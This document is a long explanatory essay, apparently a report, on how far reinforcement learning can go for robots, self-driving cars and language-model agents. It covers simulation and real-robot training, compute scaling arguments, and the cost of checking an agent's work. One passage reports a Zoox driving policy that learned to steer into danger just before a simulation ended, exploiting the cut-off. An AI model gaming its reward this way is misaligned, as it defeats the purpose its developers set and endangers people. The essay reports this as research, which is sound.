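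OpenAI's own numbers allow a rough test of whether the gap is growing. Fitting METR's formula to each month's two success rates, assuming the two groups of tasks are 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 133 minutes in October. That horizon doubles about every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still fast. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Naam's pessimism about growth therefore fits the 80% figures much better than the 50% ones.

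The 80% estimate is fragile because it extends a line through two points to tasks far shorter than any in the data. If October's success rate on the longer tasks were 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes. Changes in what researchers delegate could also have affected any of these numbers.

One pattern in the October figures is less sensitive to such details. At OpenAI, the kind of work predicted success better than its length did. Doubling a task's length lowered the success rate only from 46% to 35%, while the rates for different kinds of work ranged from 25% to 79%. A company deciding what to hand over to an agent would learn more from trying it on a few hundred of its own claims, sorted by kind, than from any time horizon measured in hours. It might find that straightforward claims need only a spot check, while disputed ones still have to go to a clerk.

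## What limits learning for goals in the physical world?

Most of the training described so far depends on attempts that use few resources and start afresh every time, and physical work offers few of these. When a software agent mishandles an expense claim during training, it wastes a little computing and the training program can reload the claim at once, but when a robot drops a cup of coffee, someone has to wipe the floor and set out another cup. The RL Feasibility Index excludes physical work, which accounts for 43.9% of all occupational tasks.

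### Why practice is expensive

Suppose a robot arm learns to pack parcels, and each attempt takes a minute. Ten thousand attempts take 167 hours, or about a week if the arm runs nonstop. R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would take the arm ten years. Someone also has to unpack the box after each attempt. At 20 seconds each time, that takes 56 hours for 10,000 attempts.

*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists nine obstacles that laboratory research tends to leave out. A system may have to learn from old logs or from few new attempts. It may have to handle many continuously varying measurements and controls, stay within safety limits, and cope with conditions that it cannot observe or that change over time. The reward may be vague or combine several aims, and the operators may want to understand the policy. Decisions have to arrive in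 time, and their effects may appear late. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) builds these obstacles into simulated control tasks so that researchers can measure how much each one worsens an algorithm's performance.

The shortage of attempts is often worse than the parcel example suggests, because many systems exist in only one copy. An operator with one cooling plant cannot run a thousand copies side by side, and the plant has to keep working while the policy learns. Some systems also act slowly. A plant that makes one decision an hour makes 8,760 in a year, and some systems act only once every few months.

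Dulac-Arnold and colleagues treat safety as a limit instead of a penalty:

maximise R(π) subject to Cₖ(π) ≤ Vₖ for every k

R(π) is the policy's total reward, Cₖ(π) is the amount of harm k that it causes, and Vₖ is the most that the operators allow. For the packing arm, C₁ could be the fraction of parcels it crushes, with V₁ set at one in 10,000. If the designer only subtracted points for each crushed parcel, the policy could earn the points back by working faster. However, the logs of a well-run plant contain few violations to learn from, and operators often don't write the limits down. Some training methods let the policy break the limits during training and keep it within them only afterwards, which is too late if the first violation wrecks the machine.

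The machine also changes as motors wear, pipes clog and pumps lose efficiency, mostly where no sensor can detect it. Sensors also can't always show whether the robot has reached its goal. A program can compare a payment with the correct amount, but a person usually has to judge whether a shirt is neatly folded.

### Training in a simulator

Developers avoid many of these problems by training in a simulator, where a robot can fall a million times without damage. The policy then has to control a real robot that differs from the simulated one, and researchers call the resulting loss of performance the simulation-to-reality gap.

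Suppose the simulated parcel weighs 10 newtons, about a kilogram, and the arm holds it between two fingers with a friction coefficient of 0.5. The arm must squeeze with at least 10 / (2 × 0.5) = 10 newtons. If the reward favours gentle handling, the policy learns to squeeze with barely more than that. If the real cardboard has a coefficient of 0.4, holding it requires a 12.5-newton squeeze, so the parcel falls.

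The usual remedy is domain randomisation, in which the simulator randomly varies friction, weight, delays and sensor noise between attempts. If the friction coefficient varies between 0.3 and 0.7, a policy with a fixed grip has to squeeze with 16.7 newtons to hold every parcel. This keeps the real parcel in place, but the arm squeezes harder than most parcels need and may crush a fragile one. A policy that can sense slipping can do better by tightening its grip only when necessary.

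The robot maker Figure trained the low-level controller of its humanoid robots in this way. *Introducing Helix 02* reports that training used more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments with extensive randomisation, and that the controller then transferred directly to real robots. With that many environments running at normal speed, 10,000 one-minute attempts would take a minute.

Simulation works less well for things that are hard to model. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues give data-centre cooling and the handling of soft objects as examples. The precision a task requires also matters. In *Where Autonomy Works* (2026), a report for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it grasps a glass. They conclude that skills learned in simulation transfer more reliably for moving around than for handling objects.

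Other people are also hard to simulate. In *Scaling Is All You Need*, Harmel, Paras and colleagues (2023) trained a driving policy at the self-driving company Zoox. They ruled out practice on real roads because RL needs bad examples, which here would include hitting pedestrians. Their simulator used 6,000 hours of recorded driving in San Francisco. The policy controlled one car, while all other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever that car did. Training took 2.5 billion steps, or nearly 140,000 hours of driving at five steps per second, and reduced the failure rate by 64% compared with the best earlier method.

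However, replayed traffic cannot react. If the policy brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, the car behind may run into its car, although a real driver would have slowed down. When the policy's inputs included the time remaining, it also learned to steer into danger just before a scenario ended, because the simulation would stop before the crash. Harmel and colleagues therefore removed the time remaining from its inputs.

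In self-play, copies of the policy also drive the other cars, so the traffic reacts to what each car does. In 2025, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple used self-play to train a policy over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, without recorded human driving. It outperformed earlier systems on three driving benchmarks. These results come from simulators, so they are weaker evidence about real roads.

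### Where it has worked on real machines

Reinforcement learning has succeeded outside the simulator in drone racing. In 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues reported that a drone with a policy trained in simulation had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. They had recorded how the real drone's flight differed from the simulated flight and added those differences to the simulator before further training.

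Degrave and colleagues (2022) trained a policy in a physics simulator to control the 19 magnetic coils that confine the plasma in an experimental Swiss fusion reactor. The goal was a plasma of a given shape, position and current. The policy ran on the real reactor without further training and produced plasmas of several shapes.

Commercial cooling had no simulator of comparable quality. Luo and colleagues (2022) instead trained their system on data recorded at the buildings, and it reduced energy use by about 9% and 13% in live trials at two sites. Mistakes in cooling usually do less harm than mistakes in a fusion reactor, since a poor setting often wastes some electricity before anyone has to correct it.

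All three goals were narrow and easy to measure. The drone and the reactor also had accurate simulators, while a policy that learned from limited data was good enough for the cooling plants. Rivière and Denain found a similar pattern in commercial robots. Roboticists estimate that Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads boxes in warehouses with more than 99% reliability, but an employee has to bring it to the right place first.

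### Practising on real robots

Each of those systems learned one kind of job. Newer robots use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction such as "make me an espresso" and output movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on pictures and text, then train it on recordings of people operating robots by remote control.

Imitation alone cannot be expected to make a robot much better than its demonstrations. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe how the company Physical Intelligence added RL on real attempts, using a method called RECAP. People label each attempt a success or a failure, and sometimes take control to correct a mistake. Every step costs 1 point, a successful finish costs nothing and a failure brings a large penalty, so faster successes score higher. A second network estimates the value V of each moment, which for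 a successful attempt is minus the number of steps still needed. The advantage of an action is then

A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(afterwards) − V(before)

Suppose the network predicts 1,000 more steps to fold a shirt, and 50 steps later it predicts 900. The robot has used 50 steps to get 100 steps closer, so its advantage is A = −50 − 900 + 1,000 = +50. If the robot instead drops a sleeve and the prediction rises to 1,100, A is −150. The training program labels an action "positive" if its advantage is above a threshold and "negative" otherwise, then trains the robot's model on all the actions with their labels. When the robot works, its instruction includes the label "positive", which steers it towards actions that went with faster progress. Failed attempts are useful too, because the model also learns what "negative" actions look like.

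To learn to fold T-shirts and shorts, the robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, without human corrections. With a limit of 200 seconds per attempt, a round takes at most 17 hours of robot time. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and the number of successful folds per hour rose by 50% over the two rounds. Assembling cardboard boxes took 960 attempts per round, 360 of them with human corrections. With a ten-minute limit per attempt, a round takes at most 160 hours. Output fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second, when the robots folded and labelled boxes with about 90% success.

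The improved models made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours, and assembled boxes for a factory. They needed so few attempts because they had already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from what people show it, their system explores little beyond what the starting model already does. Their results are good evidence that practice improves a skill, but weak evidence that a robot can work out how to reach a goal nobody has demonstrated. People also still labelled the attempts and reset the scene.

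Physical Intelligence has since worked on reducing the practice that robots need. According to its research list, its *RL Token* (2026) method trains on precise tasks with a few hours of data.

More robots shorten the wait. A fleet of 96 could make 10,000 one-minute attempts in under two hours. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a fleet of that size that pools its attempts to train a shared policy. When an attempt fails, a program takes roughly the last three seconds before the failure and finds the ten most similar stretches in successful attempts by any robot. Training then repeats those stretches more often, so the policy gets more practice copying actions that worked in similar situations.

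The policies succeeded in 93.3% to 99.2% of attempts on five tasks, each tested 120 times on two robots that had supplied no training data. On phone packaging, success rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, or two failures in 120 attempts. At that failure rate, a robot packing one phone a minute would fail about eight times in an eight-hour shift.

On average, a robot in the fleet developed a fault every 22 minutes, or roughly once every 35 hours per robot. The other robots kept working, and faults took up only 1.3% of total robot time. The fleet needed no new demonstrations after its initial training, but people still reset the scene and judged each result, so adding robots also adds human work.

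### Why reusing old attempts is hard

GRPO learns from attempts by the current model, or a recent version of it, and then discards them. This makes sense when attempts are easy to produce. Robot attempts are hard enough to collect that developers want to use each one many times, and to learn from attempts by older policies and by people. Researchers call methods that can do this off-policy. *Q-learning is not yet scalable* (Park, 2025) cites a robot dog that used such a method to learn to walk in 20 minutes of real-world practice.

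Q-learning, which DQN used for Atari games, is the most common off-policy method. It updates its estimate of future reward at each step using the estimate for the next step, so an error in the later estimate passes into the earlier one. Suppose each step adds an error of 0.001 and finishing the task earns a reward of 1. Without discounting, the errors over 1,000 steps add up to 1, as large as the reward. The estimates may then rank a useless first move above a good one.

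Park reports an experiment on whether more data solves the problem. The researchers used simulated tasks that took more than 1,000 steps, such as moving cubes, solving puzzles and steering a humanoid through a maze. They supplied up to a billion recorded steps, about 1,000 times the usual amount, and made sure the data contained what was needed to solve each task. None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks, and their performance often stopped improving far below the best possible level. Larger models and longer training did not help.

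Shortening the chain helped. One technique adds up the real rewards of several steps before it uses an estimate. With ten steps per link, the 1,000-step example has 100 links and a total error of 0.1. Another technique, which worked even better, uses one policy to choose intermediate goals and another to reach them. But these techniques reduce the error only by a constant factor, so in the example, a task ten times as long brings the total error back to 1.

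RECAP avoids the long chain of estimates by training its value network on the final outcome of each recorded attempt. The drawback is that these values describe how well the people and older policies did from each moment, not how well the best possible policy would do. Amin and colleagues accept this because the simpler estimate proved reliable. The fleet method copies successful actions and uses no learned values. Both methods work on tasks of a few minutes, where they can learn from whole successful attempts. Neither solves the problem Park describes of learning a long task from recordings that contain only pieces of the solution.

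### Unfamiliar homes and factories

A robot that works well where it trained may fail in another building. Rivière and Denain call this lack of transfer the main bottleneck for useful robots, and advise against assuming transfer unless a developer has demonstrated it. They report that ByteDance's GR-RL robot threaded shoelaces with 83% success, and that a Google DeepMind robot laced shoes about four times slower than a person. Neither demonstration included a different kind of shoe.

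Training on a wider range of data has helped. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes a general model from April 2026 that matched Physical Intelligence's separate RL-trained models on laundry, espresso and box tasks without extra training for each. Its training data included attempts by those earlier models, and it did worse when such recorded attempts were left out. One robot's practice can therefore improve a model that controls many others.

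The same model folded T-shirts with 80% success on a heavier type of robot, although its training included no laundry data from that type. Ten experienced operators trying this by remote control for the first time succeeded 80.6% of the time. The model often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks it had trained on, compared with 60 to 80% on unfamiliar tasks or combinations of task and robot. Ai and colleagues warn that the training data is too large to establish which tasks are new to the model.

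In September 2026, Figure tested a new model, Helix 2.5, in 30 homes where the company had collected no data. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes strict scoring rules. A robot tidying a living room had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket, with at most a minute per toy. A folded towel's four corners had to meet within an inch. Partial success and any human intervention for safety counted as failure. The robots completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. An otherwise identical model without Figure's earlier training on human behaviour succeeded about 9% of the time.

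The earlier training used video of people doing everyday things, recorded with phones and wearable cameras, so the comparison shows the value of watching a lot of varied human activity, not of practising by trial and error. The strict scoring also understates what robots can do, since a robot that puts away each toy with 96% reliability clears a room of 14 toys only 56% of the time.

Factories can remove much of this variety. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, an earlier Figure robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The plant added safety barriers and improved its 5G network for the trial. Changing the surroundings to suit the machine also let robots fit windscreens on assembly lines.

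Companies that cannot change their surroundings have to keep collecting data. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how the company's partners record demonstrations, train the model, test it on the robot and use the failures to decide what to record next. One partner took four days to get a robot to smooth the edges of parts used in its own assembly. The partners' robots mostly receive their commands from models running in remote data centres, and some had trouble with network connections. Connection problems matter because robots like Physical Intelligence's need up to 50 joint commands a second, although the model can send them in short batches.

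Homes vary more than factories, and each household has too few repetitions to justify such a routine. The robot maker 1X advertises its home robot NEO for $20,000. Market Business News reports that NEO will arrive with only basic autonomy, and that owners can book a human expert to supervise it remotely on unfamiliar or complicated tasks.

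## Can more reinforcement learning keep up the pace?

Robots can make only a limited number of attempts, but a language model can make as many as its developer will pay for. DeepSeek used about 100,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero's RL, where a GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip. According to Khatri and colleagues, this was 3.75% of the compute it had used for pre-training, the earlier stage in which the base model learns to predict text. Because RL started from such a small share, developers could multiply its compute many times without a large bill. OpenAI increased it more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3, and xAI did about the same between Grok 3 and Grok 4.

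AI agents' time horizons grew unusually fast in the same period. If RL was the reason, how long that pace lasts depends on how long developers can keep multiplying the amount of RL they use.

### Why the next tenfold increase costs more

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that more RL could not keep up the pace for much longer. Ord started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, both showing the model's score on the AIME mathematics contest. One plots the score against the computing used for RL, and the other against inference compute, the computing a model uses to answer a question, which grows as it thinks for longer. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but each axis covers roughly a hundredfold increase on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase takes up the same distance.

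A hundred times more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%. A hundred times more RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so Ord took the RL line to be half as steep. At that slope, going from 20% to 80% would take four tenfold increases in RL, or 10,000 times more, compared with two for inference. Ten times more RL would raise the score about as much as three times more inference.

A later OpenAI chart supports the rule. Over a 10,000-fold increase in RL, ending with the training of o3, the score on another version of the AIME rose from about 26% to 88%. o1 also needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to do equally well. But these figures were read off the chart by eye, and 10,000 is a round number. At 33 points per hundredfold increase, a 60-point rise takes about 4,000 times as much RL, while on the o3 chart it takes about 7,000 times as much.

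The computing each step requires depends on how much RL already uses. The table counts pre-training as 1 unit of computing and follows Ord's illustration, in which o1's RL took 0.01 units and o3's took 0.1.

| RL | Pre-training plus RL | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

By Ord's rule, each step down the table gives about the same improvement as tripling the amount of thinking the model does. The step from o1 to o3 added 9% to total training compute. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, the next step raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pre-training compute, a 5.5-fold increase.

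A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had already reached that point. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind, and expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase. Each generation of GPT models used about 100 times more pre-training than the last, and other researchers had equated such a jump with about 1,000 times more inference, or three tenfold increases. Ord estimated that RL would need twice as many, which is a million times more RL. To do that, xAI would have to replace each of the 200,000 chips behind Grok 4 with five data centres of 200,000 chips each.

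If Ord is right, further progress depends mostly on letting models think for longer. A developer can spread the cost of RL over every expense claim its customers process, but longer thinking raises *c*, the cost of running the system on each claim.

### How firm is the rule?

Ord estimated the slopes from a few points, all from one kind of mathematics test and one company's methods at the time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) stresses how much the method matters. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe improved more than twice as fast as GRPO for the same increase in computing. If OpenAI's RL line became twice as steep, 100 times more RL would achieve the gain that Ord says needs 10,000 times more. But those experiments were much smaller than the training of o1 or o3, so the improvement may not hold at that scale.

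The slope may be shallow partly because attempts get longer during training. In the online discussion of his essay, Ord notes that R1's answers grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 during training, roughly in proportion to the amount of training so far. Total computing then grows with the square of the number of training steps, so 100 times more computing allows only 10 times more steps, which alone would halve the slope. Developers can counter this by limiting the length of attempts, as DeepSeek now does with its effort penalty.

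A commenter there blamed the tasks as well. RL started so small that adding computing was cheaper than adding good tasks, so models may have adapted too closely to the tasks they had. As computing gets more expensive, developers have more reason to buy better tasks, which should steepen the slope. The commenter guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases in computing as pre-training does for the same gain, while Ord's figures imply three times as many. If the commenter is right, a gain that takes 100 times more pre-training would need 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL, instead of a million. Nobody has measured this, but the forecast depends heavily on the slope, which developers are working to improve.

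Another commenter argued that RL and inference are not interchangeable. A model stops improving after a certain amount of thinking, and RL raises the level at which it stops, so a model with more RL can do tasks that the earlier model would fail however long it thought. Ord accepts this but answers that most of the benefit comes from longer thinking, which somebody still has to pay for.

That cost falls quickly, though. Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. One used about 43 million tokens in April 2025, and the other about 5 million that December. The newer model's tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell to about a third in eight months. At that rate it would fall fivefold in a year, the lower end of Epoch AI's rough estimate of five to ten times a year. Ord's argument therefore applies more to the cost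 of doing something for the first time than to the cost of doing it a year or two later.

### What happens when researchers add only computing

Published experiments with known amounts of computing are far smaller than the leading developers' training runs, but they can separate the effects that OpenAI's charts mix together. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model of 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems to measure progress. The scores followed an S-shaped curve that levels off. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run closely predicted the scores over the next 50,000.

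Early in training such a curve is hard to tell from a steady rise, as Cheng and colleagues found with Qwen. The gains in OpenAI's charts, and the steady rise in training scores that Meta reported in April 2026 for its model Muse Spark, therefore do not rule out a ceiling. In one comparison, the curve for Khatri's recipe had a steepness B of about 2. With that value, a run has made half its eventual gain at the midpoint of the curve, 90% with three times as much computing and 99% with ten times as much.

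However, the ceiling depends on the model, the method and the problems. Allowing attempts of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, and so did training on more problems at each step. A much larger model beat the 8-billion-parameter model's best results with a sixth of the RL computing.

A different team, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, asked how to divide a fixed budget. They used about 120,000 GPU-hours and three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The number of attempts in a run is

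C = problems per step × attempts per problem × steps

so making more attempts at each problem leaves fewer steps. With 32 problems per step, the best number of attempts per problem rose with the budget and then stopped rising. On problems that one of the base models solved 30 to 60% of the time, 512 attempts did as well as any larger number up to 2,048. On problems that it almost never solved, the best number levelled off sooner. Extra attempts made success more consistent on the easier problems, and on the hard ones they uncovered rare successes to reinforce. The team expected a limit of this kind for a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, because more attempts cannot replace new material to learn from.

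In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind increased the model's size along with the amount of training. They trained neural networks to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, rather than using language models. They gave each trained player an Elo rating, as in chess, based on how often it outscored the others. The rating rose by about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for every tenfold increase in computing. With a lead of that size, a player outscores one trained with a tenth of the computing nearly 80% of the time.

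They fitted this trend to runs of up to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations and tested it on runs 100 times larger. The players in both games kept improving in the larger runs, but fell about 80 points short of the forecast. Even those runs used only about a millionth of the 10²⁵ operations that Ord gives for pre-training a leading language model.

In Craftax, a smaller network also temporarily beat a larger one. The players first learned to fight enemies, then stopped fighting once they had learned to enter the dungeon. Replacing one skill with another takes no extra capacity, so the smaller network did better because it could play more of the game with the same amount of computing. Zheng and colleagues doubt that any single law holds for every environment. A developer who wants to forecast gains on expense claims would therefore have to measure a curve for that work.

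### How much of training is now RL?

The crucial number in Ord's table is RL's share of training, which the leading developers say little about. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), an online question-and-answer session from February, Ord estimated that RL could still grow about tenfold before it matched pre-training. This implies that RL was about a tenth the size of pre-training, or 9% of the two combined. He thought developers had enough computing power for another tenfold increase after that.

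Cursor gives a far higher figure for its programming model Composer 2.5. It built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and reports that 85% of the computing went into the training that Cursor added. RL accounts for only part of that. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush explains that Cursor trained the previous version from the same open model, first continuing pre-training on text rich in code and then applying RL. Cursor could also put such a large share of the computing into its own training because Moonshot had paid for the base model. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with ten times the total computing.

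Rush also reports that better pre-training improved the results of later RL, and Khatri and colleagues found a higher ceiling for a larger model. Together, these findings suggest that developers will have to keep expanding pre-training to get the most from RL. Ord suggested that a good ratio of pre-training to RL to inference might be 3:1:2.

Even knowing RL's exact share of the computing in one training run would not reveal how a company divides all its computing. Epoch AI found that final training runs account for a minority of research and development computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest includes experiments, and no published figure shows how many of them concern RL.

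Once RL takes up a stable share of a company's computing, it can grow only as fast as the total. A chart from OpenAI that Tremlett and Ord discuss shows the company's computing tripling each year. At that rate a tenfold increase takes about two years, while OpenAI made the tenfold increase in RL computing from o1 to o3 in less than one. So RL can keep growing, but not at its early pace.

### Which forecasts has 2026 tested?

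SemiAnalysis wrote in January 2026 that major gains were coming from the increase in RL computing. An online analysis published soon afterwards used the same explanation to forecast a slowdown. Time horizons had grown about tenfold a year since 2024, up from about threefold, although computing had not grown any faster. The analyst concluded that RL had given developers roughly two extra years of progress at almost no cost. The analyst expected growth in time horizons to slow during 2026, as RL became a sizeable part of developers' costs, and to return to its old pace in 2027.

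Other people argued that developers had scaled up RL with poor environments, and that progress would jump once they had good ones. The AI safety group Redwood Research disagreed in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (September 2025). It argued that developers had been improving their environments all along, so the trend already included those improvements. If developers now put more effort into environments, they would take it from other work that was nearly as useful.

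Redwood Research expected environments to improve a good deal. A large developer could spend $1 billion on them, a twentieth of its budget, which would buy a million environments at $1,000 each. But building them would take time, and the benefit would arrive gradually.

The predicted slowdown had not happened by November 2026, when METR's time horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months, almost the same rate as at the start of the year. Either RL had more room to grow than the analyst thought, or larger base models and better tasks made up the difference. It is too early to judge the forecast for 2027.

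Ord's forecast has barely been tested yet, because in February he expected only "a bit of slowdown" in 2026 and an appreciable one from 2027. He also warned that METR's time horizons could keep rising just because developers spent more on inference, since the measure takes little account of cost. Spending has risen, as OpenAI researchers' growing use of agents shows. A fair test of Ord's argument would compare what successive models can do for the same money, which time horizons don't show.

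Redwood Research extrapolated that agents would complete half of all month-long, easily checked software tasks by about September 2028, which has turned out too slow. Starting from GPT-5's horizon of two to three hours, that date requires a doubling about every six months, and the rate METR has measured is much faster. This does not show that better environments caused the faster rate. DeepSeek attributes nearly all the gains from its latest RL to better tasks and environments, which supports the people who expected a jump, but it changed the base model at the same time.

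The fastest way to get more environments would be for models to build them. A reader who replied to Redwood Research thought this could plausibly lead to models that improve themselves. Redwood Research expected the effect to build gradually, and guessed that models would need to succeed at day-long tasks 80% of the time before they could do the work mostly alone, perhaps three years later. OpenAI's agents already succeed without help in 29% of attempts, which is useful to a developer that can discard the failures.

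## How soon could work given as goals be automated?

Employers pay for whole jobs, in which each task feeds into the next, but forecasts of automation usually start from the single tasks a model can finish. Errors compound across steps, so a system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes ten steps only 60% of the time and fifty steps 8% of the time. To complete ten steps 95% of the time, it would have to get each one right 99.5% of the time. Few systems are that reliable, so somebody has to check the work, and the cost of checking largely determines which work is worth handing over.

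### What a success rate is worth

Suppose an employer lets an agent repeat a task until a checker accepts the result. Each attempt succeeds with probability p and costs c to run and k to check. The agent needs 1/p attempts on average, so a finished task costs

(c + k) / p

In *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2025) apply the same rule to a person working with AI, dividing the time one try takes by its chance of success.

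OpenAI puts the agent's success rate at 46% on requests that would take a person two to four hours. In an example with illustrative dollar amounts, a person would do such a task for $300, and each attempt by the agent costs $20 to run. If checking each attempt costs $60, a finished task costs $80 / 0.46, or about $174, and the employer saves $126. If checking costs $150, a finished task costs about $370, and the employer would do better to give the task to the person.

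Delegation breaks even when checking costs $118 (0.46 × $300 − $20). The threshold is the same if a person redoes the task after one failed attempt, as the claims clerk did, though the savings differ. With $60 checks, that arrangement costs an average of $242 per task.

The formula assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success. This is often false, as METR's results for GPT-5 show. The model failed every attempt at about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours. If an agent can't do a task, it will keep failing while the employer pays for each attempt and check. It is safer to give up after a failure or two and pass the task to a person.

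A better model can make expensive checking affordable. When each check costs $150, raising the success rate from 46% to 90% cuts the cost per success from $370 to $189. Cheaper checking can reduce the cost by about as much without any improvement in the model.

### Why steps next to each other get automated together

Demirer and colleagues extend this calculation to a sequence of steps. In their model, a person can do a step by hand, or have an AI system do it and check the result. Several steps can also form a chain, in which the AI system uses the output of each step in the next and a person checks only the final output.

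Suppose a complicated expense claim has three steps. A clerk takes 10 minutes to copy out the receipts, 4 to decide which rule applies and 10 to write to the employee. An AI system succeeds 95% of the time at copying, 60% at choosing the rule and 95% at writing, and the clerk needs 3 minutes to request and check each attempt. With AI, copying and writing then take about 3.2 minutes each on average. Choosing the rule would take 3 / 0.6 = 5 minutes, so the clerk does that step faster by hand, and the whole claim takes about 10.3 minutes.

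In a chain, the AI system does all three steps and the clerk checks only the letter. All three succeed together 54% of the time, so the claim takes 3 / 0.54, or about 5.5 minutes. Automating the choice of rule saves time even though the clerk is better at it than the AI system, because the AI system also does the steps before and after it. This works only if a quick look at the letter reveals mistakes made earlier. If checking the finished claim took 6 minutes, the chain would take about 11 minutes, and it would be faster for the clerk to choose the rule by hand.

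Chains can also make progress look sudden. Demirer and colleagues write the chance of success at a step as αᵈ, where α is the AI's general quality and d is the step's difficulty for it. If a person finishes a ten-step job in 30 minutes, each step has d = 1, and checking the end of the chain takes 15 minutes, then the expected time with AI is 15 / α¹⁰ minutes. That is 43 minutes when α is 0.90 and 31 when it is 0.93, so the employer changes nothing. When α passes about 0.933, the expected time falls below 30 minutes and all ten steps move to the AI system at once.

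Demirer and colleagues looked for signs of this in data on American occupations. They combined lists of tasks with records of how people use Anthropic's models, and used a GPT model to order each occupation's tasks. Tasks done by AI tended to come in unbroken runs. Occupations whose AI-suitable tasks were scattered used AI less than equally exposed occupations whose suitable tasks were adjacent. When similar tasks appeared in different occupations, they were more likely to be automated where AI already did a neighbouring task. The runs alone are weak evidence, because neighbouring tasks tend to resemble each other. The comparison of similar tasks across occupations is better evidence, although it depends on a language model's ordering of the tasks.

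Automation may also start slowly because people learn by doing, according to *Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper. A clerk who reads receipts all day learns what an honest hotel bill looks like and so settles disputes faster. If software takes over the reading, the clerk may still read some receipts to stay good at settling disputes, and the company gains little. The company gains far more when software can settle disputes too, because nobody needs the practice. The paper adds that the gains could be larger still if machines also learn by doing and can cover a wider range of tasks than any one person.

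Both models allow a long period in which AI does many tasks while output and employment barely change. The weak relationship between the RL Feasibility Index and job postings is therefore consistent with either rapid automation later or none.

### From tasks to occupations

Some jobs survive even when AI can do most of their tasks. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) covers 921 occupations, which account for about 148 million American jobs. It sorts them by whether AI can do a meaningful share of the tasks, whether a person still has to deliver, supervise or answer for the work, and whether a lower price would raise demand enough to keep people employed.

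| Group | Share of jobs (%) | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18 | Data-entry clerks, telemarketers, proofreaders |
| Likely to reorganise | 24 | Lawyers, accountants, software developers |
| Could grow with AI | 12 | Tutors, personal financial advisers |
| Less immediate change | 46 | Electricians, roofers, many food-service workers |

OpenAI stresses that these shares do not predict how many jobs will disappear. It has an interest in a reassuring picture, but its data give reason to doubt simpler forecasts. People in the occupations most at risk use ChatGPT about three times as much as the workforce as a whole, yet since early 2024 unemployment has risen less in those occupations than in some less exposed ones. OpenAI points out that effects could appear first in hiring, wages or entry-level work, which unemployment figures do not capture well.

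### Months to a full working day

Time horizons allow a rough calculation of when agents might handle a day's work. If the horizon is now H minutes and doubles every D months, it reaches an eight-hour day, or 480 minutes, after

D × log₂(480 / H) months

The table applies this to three horizons measured on real work. OpenAI's 50% horizon of 133 minutes comes from fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's October success rates. The 80% horizons, 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, come from Naam. The three doubling times are METR's current estimate, the rate that fits OpenAI's 50% horizons from March to October, and METR's estimate from early 2025.

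| Starting horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 50% success (133 minutes) | 7 months | 9 months | 13 months |
| OpenAI, 80% success (16 minutes) | 18 months | 25 months | 34 months |
| Google, 80% success (9 minutes) | 21 months | 29 months | 40 months |

The estimated dates for OpenAI, counted from October 2026, range from about May 2027 to August 2029. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% adds 11 to 21 months, depending on the doubling time.

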